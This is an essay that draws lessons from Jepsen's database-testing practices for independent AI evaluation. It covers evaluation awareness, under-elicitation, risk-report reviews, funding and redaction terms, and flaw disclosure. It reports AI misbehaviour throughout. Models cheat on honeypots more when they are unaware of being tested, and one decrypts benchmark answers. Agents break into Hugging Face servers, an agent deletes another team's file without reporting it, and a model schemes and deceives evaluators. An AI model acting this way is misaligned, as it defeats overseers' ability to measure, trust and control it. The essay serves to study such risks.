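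Anthropic now reports a figure of this kind for new models. An investigator that has tools to read the model's internal activity reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means awareness of being tested seems to have shaped a concrete choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

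The objection seems right, because a model that recognises a test might behave either better or worse than it otherwise would. It might behave worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, and the test would then exaggerate the danger.

One small experiment suggests that the newest models behave better when told they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. A database that behaved like this would write every message to disk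 immediately during a Jepsen test but wait two minutes to do so at other times.

The work took a couple of days, the comparison used a single environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. Fable 5.2 cheated much less than other models on a set of honeypots, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws, so its good average may partly reflect how easy honeypots are to recognise.

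### What happens when researchers suppress awareness

Researchers with access to a model's internals can try to remove its awareness of the test and see whether its behaviour changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity, which made it behave during a test as it did with real users.

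That result shows the method can work, but Hua and colleagues had built the difference in behaviour into the model themselves and knew what to look for. With an ordinary commercial model, nobody knows in advance how it should behave when it is unaware of being tested. If suppressing that awareness changes nothing, the model may behave consistently, or the adjustment may have missed the relevant part of the model. If behaviour gets worse, the adjustment may have damaged something else.

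Recognising a test also doesn't always change a model's behaviour. Two other studies described in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* found that saying it is being tested has little effect on what a reasoning model does, and that recognising a test and acting on that are separate abilities. These findings don't contradict the honeypot result, because an unprompted remark by a model is different from a line in its instructions, and the newest models may differ from earlier ones.

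Models can often recognise tests, and they have been getting better at it. Researchers don't know how much this changes the behaviour of leading models in the situations that matter most. Outside evaluators of closed models can at least run the same tasks with and without a line that announces a test, and report the difference. One outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. When an evaluator can't estimate *r*, declining to give an assessment may be the most accurate result it can report.

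### Weak tests of what a model cannot do

The same arithmetic applies when a long series of failed attempts is used to support the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous. If a model fails all 300 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably under 1%, but only with that harness, those prompts and that amount of computing time. A weak setup may have failed to bring out an ability that the model has, which is called under-elicitation. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed how large the effect of a harness can be.

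In one biology test of Mythos 5.2, teams of experts worked on difficult research problems with the model's help, and graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that the teams had significant operational problems, which may have come from "specific product surfaces and tool use" rather than the model. Better software might therefore have led to better reports. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, but asks what result would have crossed it. Unless that is specified, the test could not have refuted the claim that the model was below the threshold.

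A test can also be too easy. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR concluded that these tasks could not provide a bound. METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence that included past trends, some information from Anthropic and the model's mistakes with subtle instructions.

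Before taking a model's failure as evidence that it can't do a task, an evaluator should confirm that the harness works by giving the model similar tasks it is known to be able to do. The evaluator can then improve the prompts and tools and allow more attempts until the results stop improving. If the success rate is still rising when the money runs out, the last score is a lower limit on what the model can do. These steps won't catch a sandbagging model, although adding noise to its weights might.

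Successes need checking too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised a test of its ability to find obscure information on the web, then located and decrypted the answers. Those answers were correct, but they were not evidence of that ability.

### METR's review of a low-risk rating

Evaluators can't run 300 trials of a catastrophe, so Anthropic had to rely on indirect evidence when it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) sets out eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Another is that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects them in every situation. Others concern how far safeguards would limit the harm if a model were misaligned.

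The claim about covert abilities concerns what a model cannot do, so it could look true if testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities. The claim about unnoticed misalignment relies partly on alignment tests, which a model might recognise as tests. Anthropic lists both possibilities among the report's limitations.

Anthropic also supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, and an analysis of how it trained the current models. The four kinds of evidence may share a weakness, which would make them less convincing together. Two independent checks that each miss a problem 10% of the time will both miss it 1% of the time, but if they miss it for the same reason, such as a model recognising tests, both will miss it 10% of the time. Experience with earlier models is less reassuring if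 Anthropic judged those models with tests that had the same weakness.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues published METR's review, which they describe as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

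It is consistent to agree with a conclusion while rejecting much of the argument for it. Suppose someone who has considered only the models' limited capabilities thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is low, and a report then finds that it is. If the report's methods would reach that finding 95% of the time when the risk is low and 90% of the time when it isn't, the probability rises only to 81%. If they would wrongly find a low risk only 10% of the time, it rises to 97%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why METR's doubt about detecting higher risk is so important, since a test that almost everything passes provides very little evidence.

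METR's reason for agreeing also weakens with each stronger model. METR had confidence in the models of July 2026 partly because their capabilities were limited, but it had already found in June that its own tasks could not establish an upper limit on Mythos 5's capabilities. The rating for a later model will have to depend more on safeguards and alignment, where METR found the evidence inadequate.

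An earlier review shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used it for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had already entered an outside system during the January test, but nobody discovered this until August. METR's statement about public use was still correct, since the incident happened in testing, but the absence of known incidents was weaker evidence than it seemed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 cites such incidents as the reason the company no longer rates the risk as very low.

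### When 99% is not enough

Kyle Kingsbury thinks even an accurate pass rate can be falsely reassuring, because people run models so many times that safeguards get many chances to fail. A safeguard that stops 99% of hate speech still lets a lot through, and a model could do serious harm by giving usable instructions for a biological weapon just once. He wrote in April 2026 that he did not expect efforts to align language models to work. He argued that training a model to behave well is optional and expensive, and he expects anyone with enough money to be able to train a model without that step. In his view, nobody should give today's models the power to take actions that people could neither accept nor undo.

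A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 uses, and it will fail about 100,000 times in ten million uses. Even if an evaluator runs 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be close to 1%.

Other safety fields face the same problem and do not demand perfection. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. They also refuse to average safety with other measures of an AI agent's reliability, because an agent that is safe 99% of the time and catastrophic the other 1% could still get a good average. Their safety score is

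1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation.

An agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks with the worst severity, 1, scores 0.99, the same as an agent that breaks rules in 4% of tasks with the mildest severity, 0.25. It therefore helps to state a separate limit for the worst outcomes.

Kingsbury's position is compatible with this reply, since he allows that models may one day be predictable enough for the risk to be acceptable. The disagreement is then about what failure rate is acceptable for each action, and whether anyone can show that a model meets it. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a coding assistant if its user can reverse every change, but it would be absurd for a system that controls an aircraft.

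Testing alone could not establish the aviation target either. By the 3/*n* rule, it would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. Safety engineers also analyse how systems can fail. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in a reactor. AI developers have no comparable account of how a model's weights could produce a harmful action. They can add safeguards, and two independent ones that each fail 1% of the time would fail together only once in 10,000 attempts. But if the second safeguard is another language model, a request that gets past the first may well get past the second too.

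## Publishing the findings

Vendors often pay Jepsen to test their databases, and most prefer favorable results. In its ethics policy, Jepsen makes promises meant to let readers trust the reports anyway.

### Jepsen's promises and the reasons for them

Jepsen names the funder in every public report, so readers can allow for the funder's interests and judge how thorough the work is likely to be. Jepsen says a paid analysis gives it time to read the documentation more closely, write more aggressive tests and look for causes and workarounds with the vendor. The unpaid report on MariaDB Galera Cluster, for example, was only a brief exploration.

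Clients may help design the tests and comment on drafts. They know their own software, so they can often suggest why a test failed or how users can avoid the problem, and Jepsen includes these suggestions in the report. Clients cannot change the results, and if a database returns stale data, Jepsen will report it.

Jepsen also has the final say over the text. Its written policy used to give it only a veto over publication if it couldn't agree with a client. Jepsen's *Ethics Policy Update* explains that it never used this veto and that its contracts had given it final approval since 2016. Jepsen updated the written policy to match in July 2024. The change matters because a veto leaves readers with no report, which might suit a vendor with bad results.

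The client may delay publication by up to three months after the work ends. It can use the time to fix bugs, correct its documentation and warn customers, so readers may already have a safe version to install when they learn of a problem. A few days before the release date, Jepsen updates the report with any new fixes but does no further testing, so what the report says about those fixes may rely on the client's own account.

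Until then, Jepsen doesn't reveal that a contract exists unless the client agrees. If people knew that Jepsen had finished testing a database in March and saw no report by May, they would probably assume the worst, even if the vendor was only finishing a repair.

Jepsen publishes each report with the complete code for reproducing its findings. Normally, only Jepsen and the client see the findings before publication. The report also quotes the database's documentation to support Jepsen's reading of what the database should do. If Jepsen later discovers a mistake, it adds a clear correction or retraction to the report. Quietly editing the text would leave earlier readers with the wrong result.

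### A tester who never finds anything

Jepsen's policy also describes its conflicts of interest. When a vendor pays for a report, there is pressure to make it positive. But if Jepsen never found problems, vendors would have no reason to hire it, because it could not tell them anything new. Some clients encourage it to find faults because they think readers may take a glowing report as a sign of tampering. Jepsen has also found that users show surprising goodwill towards vendors that accept public criticism and commit to improving.

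These pressures work against each other, but nobody can show that they cancel out. A tester who needs to find problems might choose the strictest reading of an ambiguous promise. Readers can check for this in the report, but they have no similar way to tell whether the tester went easy on a client, so the pressure to please clients is more dangerous.

Jepsen also sells private analyses. Jepsen's *Consulting* mentions in-house databases, systems in early development and clients who "aren't ready for a public Jepsen analysis". A vendor could therefore pay for a private test, fix the problems it finds and then commission a public one. Its customers would still get a better database, but the public report would make the product's history look cleaner than it was. The published reports are only some of Jepsen's analyses, and readers can't judge how safe a database is from the lack of a report.

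### The terms AI evaluators get

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR's team at Anthropic has six members. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations in November: METR, Apollo Research, the interpretability company Goodfire and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

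| Jepsen's promise | What AI evaluators and developers do |
|---|---|
| Name the funder | METR takes no fee from the companies it assesses but accepts free use of their models. Anthropic pays Accenture. |
| Clients comment but cannot change results | Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require redactions. |
| The tester controls the text | METR and Apollo Research publish their own reports. Other results appear only in a developer's system card. |
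| Delay of up to three months | OpenAI has rules on publication and disclosure periods. |
| Silence about contracts | METR treats some relationships with developers as confidential. OpenAI's evaluators announced their pilots in advance. |
| Complete code | Readers can seldom repeat a test, because the test items or the model are private. |
| Visible corrections | METR has published the original and revised versions of a review, with a list of differences. |

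AI evaluators resemble Jepsen most in how they handle corrections. When METR revised its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it kept both versions available, each with an appendix on what had changed (METR, 2026). Readers who had relied on the first version could see which judgements to reconsider.

AI evaluators would find a three-month delay harder to copy. METR published its review of Anthropic's mid-July models on 5 November, almost four months later. Adding three months for repairs would have pushed the review into February, when few people would still have been deciding whether to use those models. A shorter limit seems better for AI, perhaps with an exception for serious flaws that a developer needs more time to fix.

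### FrontierMath and the question of who pays

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3's result on the benchmark. The following month, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the benchmark's problems had not known about the funding.

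Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said that, in hindsight, Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the contributors. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch was holding back. Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the material for training.

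None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But mathematicians might have refused to contribute, and readers of the original paper might have asked about OpenAI's access, if they had known who was paying.

Jepsen also keeps its contracts confidential before publication and shows its tests to the client first, so neither practice is improper in itself. However, Jepsen names the funder on the day it publishes its findings, whereas Epoch named its funder six weeks after publishing. Early access is also less useful to a database vendor than to a model developer. Because Jepsen's requests are random, the vendor usually has to fix its database to pass. A developer that trains a model on a fixed list of questions can raise the model's score without making it any better at mathematics.

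An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing contracts that would prevent it from naming the funder when it first publishes. It should also disclose what the funder has seen and keep some questions the funder has never seen.

METR avoids fees from the companies it assesses. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses that METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. METR also cannot accept donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

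Credits are less of a temptation than cash because they only pay for running models. But an evaluator that can't afford $400,000 of computing needs the developer's goodwill to repeat such experiments, so METR is right to disclose the credits.

Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in a company they evaluate, yet it is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

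Tech Policy Press published one plan for pooled funding, in which frontier AI companies would pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would coordinate the first contributions from its founding members. No single company could then end an evaluator's income by withdrawing its business. The industry would still be paying, though, and the plan would only work if the companies had no say in which evaluators got the money.

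Funding matters more in AI because Jepsen's incentive to find problems may not carry over. Database vendors pay for bug reports partly because they can usually fix the bugs. If an evaluator finds that a developer's model deceives users, the developer may have no quick fix, and the finding could delay a launch. The developer would then have less reason to rehire that evaluator.

### Redaction, approval and excerpts

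For METR's November review, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. A month earlier, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also be able to require some redactions from the METR team in its offices.

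This gives METR less control over its reports than Jepsen has, but it protects the conclusion. METR bases its judgement on everything it has seen, and a redaction removes only the evidence that readers could have used to check that judgement. Readers must then trust METR more, but they know which parts of the report require that trust.

Developers have sometimes had more power than this. METR noted in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the text. According to the summary in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company when preparing the Frontier Risk Report of early 2026. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence about it would be published. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

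If a company has the right to approve the whole text, it can block publication by withholding approval. If it can only redact specified kinds of information, such as security details, the evaluator can still publish an unwelcome conclusion.

Many outside evaluators' results appear only as excerpts in the developer's system card. These excerpts can be quite critical. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included Apollo Research's advice against releasing an early version, which had schemed and deceived at high rates in Apollo's tests. But readers can't tell what the developer left out, and an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not be allowed to tell them. The simplest remedy is a contract that lets the evaluator publish its full report, or at least state publicly that the excerpt is incomplete.

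Apollo Research negotiated similar rights, which it calls "meta-transparency" rights, for its pilot at OpenAI. They allow Apollo to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refused Apollo a set of records, for instance, Apollo could disclose that it had done the assessment without them.

Such limits already matter at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and their planned investigations, but argues that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's pledge. Because the terms were published, outsiders had more than the word "embedded" by which to judge the pilot.

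A narrow scope can limit what a report reveals as much as redaction can. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine and excluded earlier incidents that occurred during training. METR disclosed this at the start of its report, so readers can see that it isn't a full account of what OpenAI's agents had done.

### Findings that evaluators can't fully publish

Publishing a database bug rarely helps anyone cause a disaster, but publishing a prompt that reliably gets instructions for a chemical weapon out of a model could. The evaluator can instead publish the success rate, the type of attack and the harness, and give the prompt only to the developer and perhaps a government body.

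Developers can use this reason to withhold too much. Anthropic says it can't share everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Withholding information protects the public only in the first case. An evaluator should ask the developer to label each redaction with the reason for it, so readers can see how much evidence was withheld to protect commercial interests.

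Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation but was writing in a personal capacity, objects to secrecy for a different reason. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could check. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't learn which methods work.

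This argument is strongest for evidence about methods, such as how a developer trained a model before testing its alignment. It is weaker for attack prompts, which people could misuse once they are published. Private access can't fully replace publication, even when the evaluator is excellent, because ten experts reading a public report may notice an error that three people in an office missed. Mathematicians and database engineers regularly find such errors in each other's work.

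Publishing test items makes them less useful, because a developer may train on them, deliberately or by collecting them from the web, and later scores will then partly measure memory. Evaluators therefore keep most items private, but this stops readers from judging whether the items were fair. One compromise is to publish a random sample and retire those items from future tests. The evaluator can also publish a hash of the complete set, a short code calculated from the files that would change if anyone altered them. When the test is out of date, the evaluator can release all the items, and anyone can use the hash to confirm that they are the originals.

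Readers can't rerun a test of a closed model the way they can rerun a Jepsen test, and if the model is internal and unreleased, they can't even try a similar test. METR's Hugging Face report is an extreme case. It describes how about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and how 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Outsiders couldn't reproduce that, but they could read the transcripts themselves if they had them.

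When a model is closed, the nearest substitute for readers rerunning the test is a second evaluator with its own access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators verify or falsify specific safety claims and report publicly. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for more rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. Both proposals would give readers a clearer verdict, but readers would still be trusting auditors instead of checking the evidence.

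Any evaluator can at least describe the test properly. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, recommends stating what the evaluation is for and what kind of use it represents, such as typical or malicious use. Sharing that information isn't dangerous and would prevent many misreadings.

### Gray Swan's public comparison

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares models from many developers. IT Business Net's *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement* (2026) reports that the tracker draws on the work of more than 23,000 red-teamers, people who try to make models misbehave. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company's own researchers write the 17 benchmarks, run new models on them and publish every result. The site had 78 model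 reports at the time.

One benchmark measures reward hacking, which is when an agent cheats to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

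The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is much too large to be chance. Small differences among the best-scoring models mean less, because the test has only 25 scenarios, each repeated several times. If each scenario counts as a single trial, even a model that never cheated in the test would have an upper bound of about 11% on its cheating rate. GPT-6.2 Sol's score of 1.1% is therefore no real evidence that it cheats more than Astra.

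Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In one held in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8% of which succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% depending on the model. Hiding the names is a good precaution, since participants might otherwise try harder to break a model from a company they dislike.

The tracker does well on several of Jepsen's promises. It has a changelog, a way to report errors, and charts and data that anyone may reuse. Like DeWitt's database benchmark, it also names the products tested. The test items are private, though, so readers have to trust that Gray Swan wrote fair ones.

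Readers should also know who runs the ranking. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model has the best reward-hacking score. The changelog also lists results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan seems to be ranking its own product. Neither fact suggests that anyone adjusted a score, but Jepsen is right to discuss personal connections in its policy. Anyone who relies on the ranking should first read Gray Swan's independence policy.

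### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who can explain records and point out what is missing. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely those employees can talk. Kelvin Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

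OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no further details.

The researchers dispute this. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, they wrote that communications about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody had explained what he had done wrong. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for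 putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. The two accounts of the METR communications don't strictly contradict each other, because an employee can be authorised to talk to an evaluator and still share something the authorisation didn't cover. But OpenAI has not described the rule or the breach, so its remaining staff can't easily tell from its statements what they may share. A cautious employee will say less than the rules allow, and an evaluator may never learn what it missed.

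Jepsen doesn't have this problem, because it can test a database without speaking to anyone at the vendor. Before starting, an embedded evaluator should agree in writing on which employees it may talk to and what they may share. The contract should also protect employees who follow those rules and let the evaluator report any pressure on them. OpenAI's November protocols include a section on discussions with employees, but it isn't yet clear how well that section will work for its new evaluators.

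### Reporting flaws that nobody was hired to find

People who discover flaws in AI models often have no contract with the company and no contact there. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that if they asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually printed passages from its training data, some with people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published at the end of November, following the 90-day wait customary in computer security. Jepsen allows its clients about the same delay.

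These researchers knew whom to contact and what to do, but many others don't. To help them, Longpre and colleagues propose a three-part system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). Researchers would use a standard flaw report that identifies the model and version, describes the problem and explains how to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw, not only security bugs, and would promise not to punish people who follow the rules. A coordination centre would pass reports to every company that might be affected.

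The coordination centre addresses flaws that affect several developers at once, which are rare in databases. A bug that loses writes in MariaDB usually affects only MariaDB, but an attack that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on models from five others. If a researcher tells only one developer and publishes after 90 days, the other five learn about the attack at the same time as the people who want to use it.

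The delay may also achieve less than it does for software. A developer can block the exact wording of an attack within days while slightly different wording still works. If the flaw is in an open-weight model, people who already downloaded the weights can keep using the old version. In those cases the report should state what the developer fixed and what still works, without printing the attack.

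Researchers who report flaws still need legal protection. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, reported that experts at its workshop with Stanford and MIT also called for legal protections, along with standard evaluation practices and better terminology. HackerOne's safe harbour provides some of the legal protection at companies that adopt it. A researcher who finds a flaw in a model from a company without such a programme can still follow the proposal's main steps by sending a complete report, naming a publication date and telling other affected developers before that date.

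## Getting the company to respond, and testing again

Jepsen can publish its findings, but it can't make a vendor fix anything. It says it aims to push vendors to make accurate claims and test their software rigorously. Its reports usually state which issues the vendor has fixed, and in which version, so outsiders can check how well this pressure works.

### Repairs at the time of publication

Some clients had repairs ready when the report came out. Kingsbury (2016), in *VoltDB 6.3*, could already direct readers to a version with fixes. Fauna had addressed almost all of the 19 issues in Jepsen's *FaunaDB 2.5.4*, and Jepsen's *YugaByte DB 1.1.9* left only one minor issue open. Later results are more varied:

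| System and year of report | Arrangement | Issues found | State at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoltDB 6.3, 2016 | Paid by VoltDB | Stale reads, dirty reads, lost updates | Fixes available in 6.4 |
| FaunaDB 2.5.4, 2019 | Paid by Fauna | 19 | Almost all addressed |
| YugaByte DB 1.1.9, 2019 | Paid by YugaByte | 3 safety issues and several others | All but 1 fixed |
| Redpanda 21.10.1, 2022 | Joint work with Redpanda | 10 | 7 resolved |
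| TigerBeetle 0.16.11, 2025 | Paid by TigerBeetle | 12 | 10 fixed, 1 documented, 1 open |
| Capela dda5892, 2025 | Paid by Capela | 22 | 2 fixed |
| MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2, 2026 | Unpaid | 4 | None fixed |
| Orkes Conductor 5.3.2, 2026 | Paid by Orkes | 9 | 5 fixed, 1 reduced, 2 open, 1 left as designed |
| ParticleDB 1.1.4, 2026 | Paid by Orkes | 96 | 86 resolved |

Most vendors that paid had fixed most of their issues by publication, while MariaDB, which did not pay, had fixed none. But the table can't show that payment caused the fixes, because a vendor that spends money on finding bugs has probably already decided to fix them.

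Clients also get more time, because they work with Jepsen for weeks and can then delay publication. Kingsbury's example of a stale read in Galera comes from a test run on 6 March 2026, and the report appeared on 16 March, so MariaDB had at most ten days to fix that problem before publication.

Payment doesn't guarantee quick repairs either. In *Capela dda5892*, Kingsbury (2025) tested an unreleased programming environment, and its maker had fixed only two problems by publication. By contrast, MariaDB's developers added a setting to prevent several anomalies after Jepsen's 2023 report, even though the report was mainly about MySQL, another company's database.

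### ParticleDB: the ten issues that remained

Orkes built ParticleDB to support Conductor, its software for running multi-step computing jobs. Some customers were already using version 1.0.0 when Orkes reworked the database for a wider release and hired Jepsen to test the result. In *ParticleDB 1.1.4*, Kingsbury (2026) reported 96 issues, most of which occurred with only one server, one client and no injected faults. Strings turned into integers, and deleted tables came back in distorted forms.

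Orkes had resolved 90% of the issues by the last version Kingsbury tested, but that version still lost committed writes during normal operation with the default settings, and it allowed lost updates at the strongest setting. For most customers, those two problems would matter more than dozens of the repairs. For Conductor, by contrast, Kingsbury (2026) reported in *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2* that Orkes had patched all three serious problems, which could make the software abandon or forget a job, and that the two errors still under investigation were minor. Readers can therefore learn little from a repair rate without a list of the problems that remain.

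Orkes says that a later version of ParticleDB resolves the other ten issues, but Kingsbury did not test that version. He also tested only a single node, because the builds Orkes supplied did not support replication.

ParticleDB's developers built it with AI, but one product is poor evidence that AI caused the bugs, especially since it had just been through a major redesign. The case does show that a vendor can now fix dozens of bugs during a single engagement, which gives the tester many new versions to check.

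Some of the repairs concerned the wording of ParticleDB's claims. Its home page advertised a formal proof, but Kingsbury had no specification to examine during the work. The page also promised "Full ACID" directly above the words "snapshot isolation", which is a weaker guarantee. Fixing a claim like that requires rewriting it or building what it promises.

### TigerBeetle: repairing the tests too

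TigerBeetle was already testing its database thoroughly in a deterministic simulator before it hired Jepsen. Kingsbury (2025), in *TigerBeetle 0.16.11*, credits much of the database's robustness to the company's tests. He still found bugs that the tests had missed, and the company worked out why.

In one test, a client asked TigerBeetle for up to nine transfers with a particular ledger number and code. It returned only one, although eight others also matched. To answer such a query, TigerBeetle searches two indexes together and uses its position in each to skip records in the other. A mistake in this skipping could end the search too early.

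Four of the vendor's own test programs searched indexes, but two of them never combined indexes. The other two did, but the records they created happened to be next to each other in both indexes, so the database never had to skip anything and the faulty code never ran. When the developers made the records less predictable, their program quickly reproduced the bug.

The simulator had also missed crashes after disk damage. It damaged whole sectors of the disk, which made a checksum fail and started a repair. Kingsbury flipped single bits instead. If the bit was in unused space, the checksum still passed because it didn't cover that space, but a later safety check detected the change and shut down the server. TigerBeetle changed the simulator to damage single bytes, reproduced the crashes and fixed them.

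Kingsbury found the missing transfers partly because he had written more than 1,600 lines of code to model almost every operation the database offers, while most Jepsen tests check only a few carefully chosen operations. An outside tester can add the most by testing differently from the vendor, since repeating the vendor's tests would probably miss the same bugs.

AI developers could respond to outside findings in the same way. Before changing a model that has failed an outside test, the developer should find out why the model passed the internal tests, and revise those tests until the current model fails them too. Otherwise the developer will have no reliable way to tell whether more training has solved the problem.

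One of TigerBeetle's design choices took longer to fix. In a three-node cluster, when one node failed, requests went from taking at most 50 milliseconds to about a hundred seconds until Kingsbury restarted the node. The primary was passing each change around a ring of nodes, so one dead node could delay those after it. Sending half the messages the other way around the ring reduced the delay to between 1 and 30 seconds. TigerBeetle made further improvements after the joint work ended, and added performance tests to its simulator.

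The only issue still open at publication was that TigerBeetle's clients retried failed requests forever. TigerBeetle defended this in its documentation, saying that an error message would wrongly imply that a request had not taken effect. Kingsbury replied that programs and people eventually stop waiting anyway, and then know even less about what happened. TigerBeetle plans to change the design.

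### Redpanda: disputing the standard

Redpanda makes a message system compatible with Kafka, a widely used system of the same type. Four days after Jepsen's 2022 report, Redpanda (2022) replied that it had fixed problems in its transactions, some of which its own tests had already found. It declined to change several other behaviours, which it described as part of the Kafka protocol's design.

Suppose one transaction sets both *a* and *b* to 0 while another sets both to 1. Even weak database isolation levels require *a* and *b* to end up equal. In Kafka's model, the two transactions' writes may mix, which could leave one value at 0 and the other at 1. Redpanda argued that this is harmless because Kafka is essentially a collection of lists that clients only add to, and that giving up a strict order makes transactions much faster.

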